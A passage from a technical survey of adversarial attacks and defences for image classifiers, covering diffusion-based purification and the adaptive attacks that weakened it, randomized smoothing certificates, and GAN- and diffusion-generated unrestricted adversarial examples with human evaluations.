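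DiffPure's advantage was larger for attacks that the network it was compared with wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value classified only 4.8% of images correctly when the attacker slightly warped them instead. DiffPure classified 55.0% correctly, since it isn't designed for one kind of perturbation.

DiffPure is slow. At t* = 0.1, processing a CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. Nie and colleagues also warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against colour changes.

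When Nie and colleagues swapped the random reverse process for its deterministic counterpart, accuracy on clean images rose slightly but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. The choice should have mattered much less if the defence worked only by cleaning the images. They suggested that the randomness protects the classifier. That may be partly right, but randomness can also obfuscate gradients, so the 70.6% may overstate the defence's robustness. They did average the attacker's gradient over 20 random runs to allow for this.

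### Better gradients

A proper attack on DiffPure has to backpropagate through about a hundred denoising steps, which takes too much memory to do directly. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) pointed out that the accuracy of this gradient depends on the numerical solver. They computed gradients through a shorter denoising process, with few enough steps to differentiate directly. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8% with the shorter process.

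Other purifiers did worse. The table gives Lee and Kim's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. "Crude gradients" are approximations of the kind that defeated PixelDefend, and "better gradients" come from PGD that directly differentiates the defence or a stand-in for it. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers the cleaned image to stay similar to the input.

| Defence | Clean images | Crude gradients | Better gradients |
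|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | 85.7% | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's own defence | 90.2% | 88.4% | 55.8% |
| Best adversarial training | 87.5% | n/a | 66.0% |

The approximation that worked so well on PixelDefend evidently fails on diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much the defense changes its input. Simple filters and JPEG compression return something close to their input, so an attacker can ignore them when estimating the gradient. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so ignoring them gives a wrong estimate. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response and mostly smooths the perturbation into something more consistent. This fits the calculation above, in which much of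 the attack survives the noise.

GDMP steers its output to stay similar to the input, which seems to have been a mistake. The same purifier's accuracy on adversarial images was 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with it, and 6.9% with a stronger form of it. Steering did raise accuracy on clean images, from 87.7% to 93.8%. It helps preserve the image's content, but when the input is adversarial, it also preserves the perturbation.

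*DiffAttack* (Kang, Dawn Song and Li, 2023) used a different method and reached almost the same figure for DiffPure. Its attack also disrupts the intermediate stages of the denoising, where the gradient is less likely to vanish. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it reduced DiffPure from 70.6% to 46.9%, and at 4/255 on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, from 40.9% to 28.1%. Later work indicates that 47% was not DiffPure's true level on CIFAR-10, even though the two methods agreed closely.

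Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combines ten such runs. It was the best purifier in their comparison but still trailed adversarial training by about ten points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, it beat adversarial training by 42.2% to 39.1%. However, the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 iterations, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. DiffPure scored 38.7% against it, well above the 28.1% that Kang and colleagues found at the same budget. The defence may well have beaten adversarial training on ImageNet only because the attack was weak.

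In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) make the more basic complaint that Lee and Kim tested their defence only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and did not design a new one for it. Many earlier defences looked good until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Purification can make an already robust network less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together than separately. But with Lee and Kim's gradients, an adversarially trained network scored 69.0% alone on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 58.2% behind a diffusion purifier. Athalye and colleagues had found no benefit from combining adversarial training with PixelDefend. Perhaps the purifier gives the attacker another component to exploit, or produces images slightly different from those the robust network trained on.

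### Repeated attempts

Diffusion purifiers add random noise, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends on the number of tries allowed. If an image fools the system on 30% of runs, a single test would usually count it as a success for the defence. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times will get at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

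Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that single tests understate the risk. They also criticise averaging gradients over random runs, because different runs may require different changes and the average may suit none of them. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reject the usual explanation of why purification works, which is that a diffusion model pulls any image back towards natural ones. They prove that a gradient-based attack in effect targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, steering the diffusion model until its outputs are adversarial. They attribute the apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that allowed only one try, and report that the defence "collapses" once they allow for repeated submissions.

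They also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which resemble natural image variation and so are hard for a denoiser to remove. *TARO* (2026) ran it against a DiffPure variant on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and measured 0.0% robust accuracy. This attack limits perceptual difference instead of the change to each colour value, so the result isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255. It still undercuts DiffPure's main advantage, its resistance to attacks that nobody had trained for. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which does much better in the same test.

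Some evidence still suggests that moving images towards the natural distribution helps. Räber and colleagues used image compression as the purifier and varied how realistic the decompressed image looked. They tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, under white-box and adaptive attacks. At 4/255, one compression model scored 34.5% with high realism and 16.3% with low realism, while JPEG scored 5.2%. The compression model's scores were 21.2% and 8.6% at 8/255, and 8.0% and 4.1% at 16/255. They argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain the difference. The realistic version still scored below the 39.1% that Lee and Kim measured for adversarial training at 4/255, although the two studies used different attacks.

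### Certified robustness

A defence with a proof doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. The best-known way to get one for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If that label has probability p_A > ½ under the noise, then no perturbation shorter than

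$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof works because shifting a Gaussian slightly can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. With σ = 0.5, colour values from 0 to 1 and "dog" winning on 84% of the copies, R is about 0.5.

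Ordinary classifiers perform badly on such noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier. They match the diffusion model's noise level to σ, remove the noise in one step and classify the result, without retraining either model. On ImageNet they certified 71% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The pipeline resembles DiffPure with a vote at the end, but the vote makes it possible to prove robustness, and obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the result.

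The proof takes computing time because the defender can only estimate p_A by sampling. Even if 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A exceeds 0.933, which limits R to 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies that all get the same label, the limit is 3.2σ. Certifying a large R therefore takes thousands of runs per image, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

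The certified radius is also small for an image with this many values. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about a third of one colour level out of 255. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 has a length of about 6, twelve times the certified radius. The certificate does cover large changes to a few values, such as moving a single one by almost half its range, which a limit of 4/255 would forbid.

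## Generating adversarial images from scratch

The attacks described so far start from an existing image and change it slightly. In 2018 Song and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't need one. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car can put stickers on a stop sign, but could also make a new sign, perhaps a smaller one with a different font. The new sign can differ from a real one by any amount, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

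Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people give to image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. Given a set T of test images, the perturbation-based adversarial examples are

$$A_p = \{x \in O \mid \exists x' \in T:\ \lVert x-x'\rVert \le \epsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\ne f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$A_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

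Every image in A_p is realistic and has o(x) ≠ f(x), so A_p lies inside A_u. A_u also contains ordinary mistakes. If a classifier is 92% accurate on test photographs, the 8% it gets wrong are all unrestricted adversarial examples. Their existence is therefore unsurprising, and the important question is how easily an attacker can generate them on demand.

### Searching a generator

The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code z, into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The team used an AC-GAN, whose generator g(z, y) also takes the desired class y. To attack a digit classifier, they can set y to 3 and adjust z until the classifier classifies the image as a different digit.

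The search minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

$$L_0 = -\log f(y_{target} \mid g(z, y_{source}))$$

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ |z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon\right)$$

$$L_2 = -\log c(y_{source} \mid g(z, y_{source}))$$

L₀ is small when the target classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. L₁ keeps each of the m latent coordinates within about ε of its value in a random starting code z⁰, because otherwise the search might always end at the same image for a given class. This ε limits changes to the code, not to pixels. L₂ is small when the AC-GAN's own classifier, c, still assigns the image to the intended class. If gradient descent fails to fool the target within a few hundred steps, the search restarts from a new random code.

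In the MNIST experiments, λ₂ was 0, so the search had no term to keep a 3 looking like a 3 and relied on the generator instead.

A slightly perturbed 3 is presumably still a 3, but a generated image may show a poorly formed 3 or no digit at all. Five workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk therefore labelled each image, choosing "N/A" if it didn't belong to any class, and the majority vote determined its label. When the team tested this procedure on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the votes matched the official labels.

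### What the attack achieved

The team first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified robustness, one by Raghunathan and others and one by Kolter and Wong. The certificates guarantee that perturbations of up to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, can cause errors on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images respectively. The team generated 1,000 images per digit against each classifier, and people gave the intended label to 86.6% and 88.8% of them. The rates were by far the lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

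Song and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't break the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images. A conference reviewer still called the comparison "somewhat misleading". The percentages also count different things. The certified bound is the share of existing images that an attacker might be able to alter to fool the classifier. The generated images all fool the classifier, because the search repeats until it finds one that does. So the 88.8% measures how often the generator produced the requested digit, and is weak evidence of how often the classifier fails.

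The same caution applies to the results for adversarially trained networks, where the attacker also chose the wrong label in advance. The success rates were 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the classifier labelled as female or male. Perturbation attacks on the same networks succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, respectively.

A perturbation attack can also defeat a certified classifier if it is allowed to make large enough changes, but those changes are easy to see. With a perturbation limit of 0.31, PGD reached 86.0% success against Raghunathan's classifier. People shown an adversarial digit next to a real one picked out the perturbed digit 92.9% of the time and the generated digit 76.8% of the time. The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Another reviewer objected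 that the perturbed digits mostly looked like normal digits on a fuzzy background, which is easy to notice on MNIST but might not be in a photograph.

### Why a small change to the code is enough

A common explanation of adversarial noise is that classifiers are nearly linear, so many tiny changes add up. Song and colleagues apply it to the latent code. Suppose that, near some starting code, the classifier's output score is roughly

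$$s(g(z,y)) \approx w_g^{\top} z + b_g$$

If z has 100 coordinates, each with a weight of 1 or −1, moving one coordinate by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.1, and moving all of them this way shifts it by 100 × 0.1 = 10.

This explains how small sensitivities add up, but not why the classifier has them. With the class fixed at 3, changing z should alter only things like the digit's slant or thickness. A good classifier's score would barely depend on these, so the weights in w_g would be close to zero.

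### Errors on likely images

The 2018 paper attributes these errors to covariate shift, even though each image is generated from a code close to a random draw and so should be likely.

The transfer results fit that explanation poorly, because errors caused by gaps in the training data should also appear in other networks trained on the same data. The team tested other classifiers on the human-confirmed MNIST images that had fooled an adversarially trained network. The same architecture without adversarial training got 95.1% of them right, compared with 99.5% of ordinary digits. The two certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%, but most of the errors were evidently specific to the attacked network. Transfer was stronger when the team also added optimised pixel noise of up to 0.3, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 78.3%, but noise that large is close to a perturbation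 attack by itself.

Athalye and colleagues found a related problem in Defense-GAN, a purifier that replaces each input with a similar image generated by a GAN. On MNIST, they showed that the GAN can generate images that are very close to a real digit and still fool the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would return such an image unchanged, but the actual defence searches imperfectly and often alters it, so their attack on the actual defence succeeded only 45% of the time.

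A GAN's distribution differs from the true one, so a GAN may readily generate images that would almost never occur in real data. An ordinary GAN doesn't provide a likelihood that could be used to check for this. In the 2018 experiments, people could pick out the generated digits about three times in four, which suggests that the GAN did produce such images.

Newer generators have the same problem to some extent. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to generate pictures for ImageNet labels. Even without an attack, a standard ResNet-50 classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with about 76% of real photographs. Ambiguous labels such as "drake" explain part of the gap. Accuracy rose to 72% after filtering, but the filter kept only labels for which the same network had already classified a generated picture correctly.

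Avoiding this objection requires data whose distribution is known exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so the true label never changed and every point reached was exactly as probable as the starting point. The attack still found errors, on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

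Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If its accuracy there is p and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Even if all the errors are packed into a cap around one pole, the cap has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, and so it comes close to nearly everything.

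So a classifier can fail on inputs of perfectly ordinary density, and on the spheres no likelihood test could catch the errors.

It is much less clear how far this carries over to photographs. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be this close, and better training could push them further away. Errors were avoidable even on the spheres, where a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data.

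### Larger datasets and human checks

The 2018 experiments used only images of digits and faces, and a reviewer doubted that the method would work on something like ImageNet. Interest in the threat model still grew quickly, and Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and others launched a contest on unrestricted adversarial examples that same year.

Software testers adopted the idea to find a classifier's mistakes before its users do. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared GANs with diffusion models and variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older kind of generator. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines latent codes and keeps the most promising. They had 364 people judge the resulting images, with two people per image. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier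 were valid and kept their intended label, for the larger of two mutation sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion models gave the most usable images on the harder datasets but did badly on MNIST digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble adapting to greyscale because it was first trained on colour pictures. In most rows, more than half of the apparent failures were not usable, so a tester who skipped the human check would badly overcount the classifier's mistakes. The ImageNet results cover only two of its 1,000 classes.

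VENOM has no such check. Its attack nudges the picture towards a chosen wrong label during denoising, and 99.18% of its images fooled the targeted ResNet-50. They fooled three other architectures 35–51% of the time, which is less impressive given that the ResNet-50 got 28% of the pictures wrong without any attack. By standard similarity measures, the attacked pictures were very close to what Stable Diffusion produced from the same noise without the attack. Much of the effect may therefore come from an ordinary small perturbation added to a synthetic picture. DiffPure, which is designed to remove such perturbations, cut the success rate to 43.7%.

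Looking real is a separate requirement from keeping the label. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate real and attacked ImageNet photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested six unrestricted attacks that alter existing photographs, three of which use diffusion models, and people noticed all six. The most convincing attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same test, and it fooled the adversarially trained target model only 8% of the time. The attack that fooled the model most often, at 92%, had the worst rating, −1.69.

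*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the 2018 experiments and returned to using a GAN. It searched for images on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example one labeling an image "lion" and the other "race car". The search could blend the two classes, so many of the 1,008 images look odd. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

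Each classifier agreed with people 49–51% of the time on the images made to target it. The average over all four had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given answer, so the result is informative only in that no classifier stood out. A classifier that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86%, which is how often the majority of the other participants correctly predicted a person's answer.

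Classifiers that the search had not targeted provide better evidence. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. As in 2018, a large part of the error was specific to the attacked network, but this time the other classifiers shared a substantial part of it. Reznik and colleagues stress that this does not refute the classifiers' robustness to small perturbations, since adversarial training constrains their answers only close to natural images. They found no sign that classifiers with higher robust accuracy agreed more with people.
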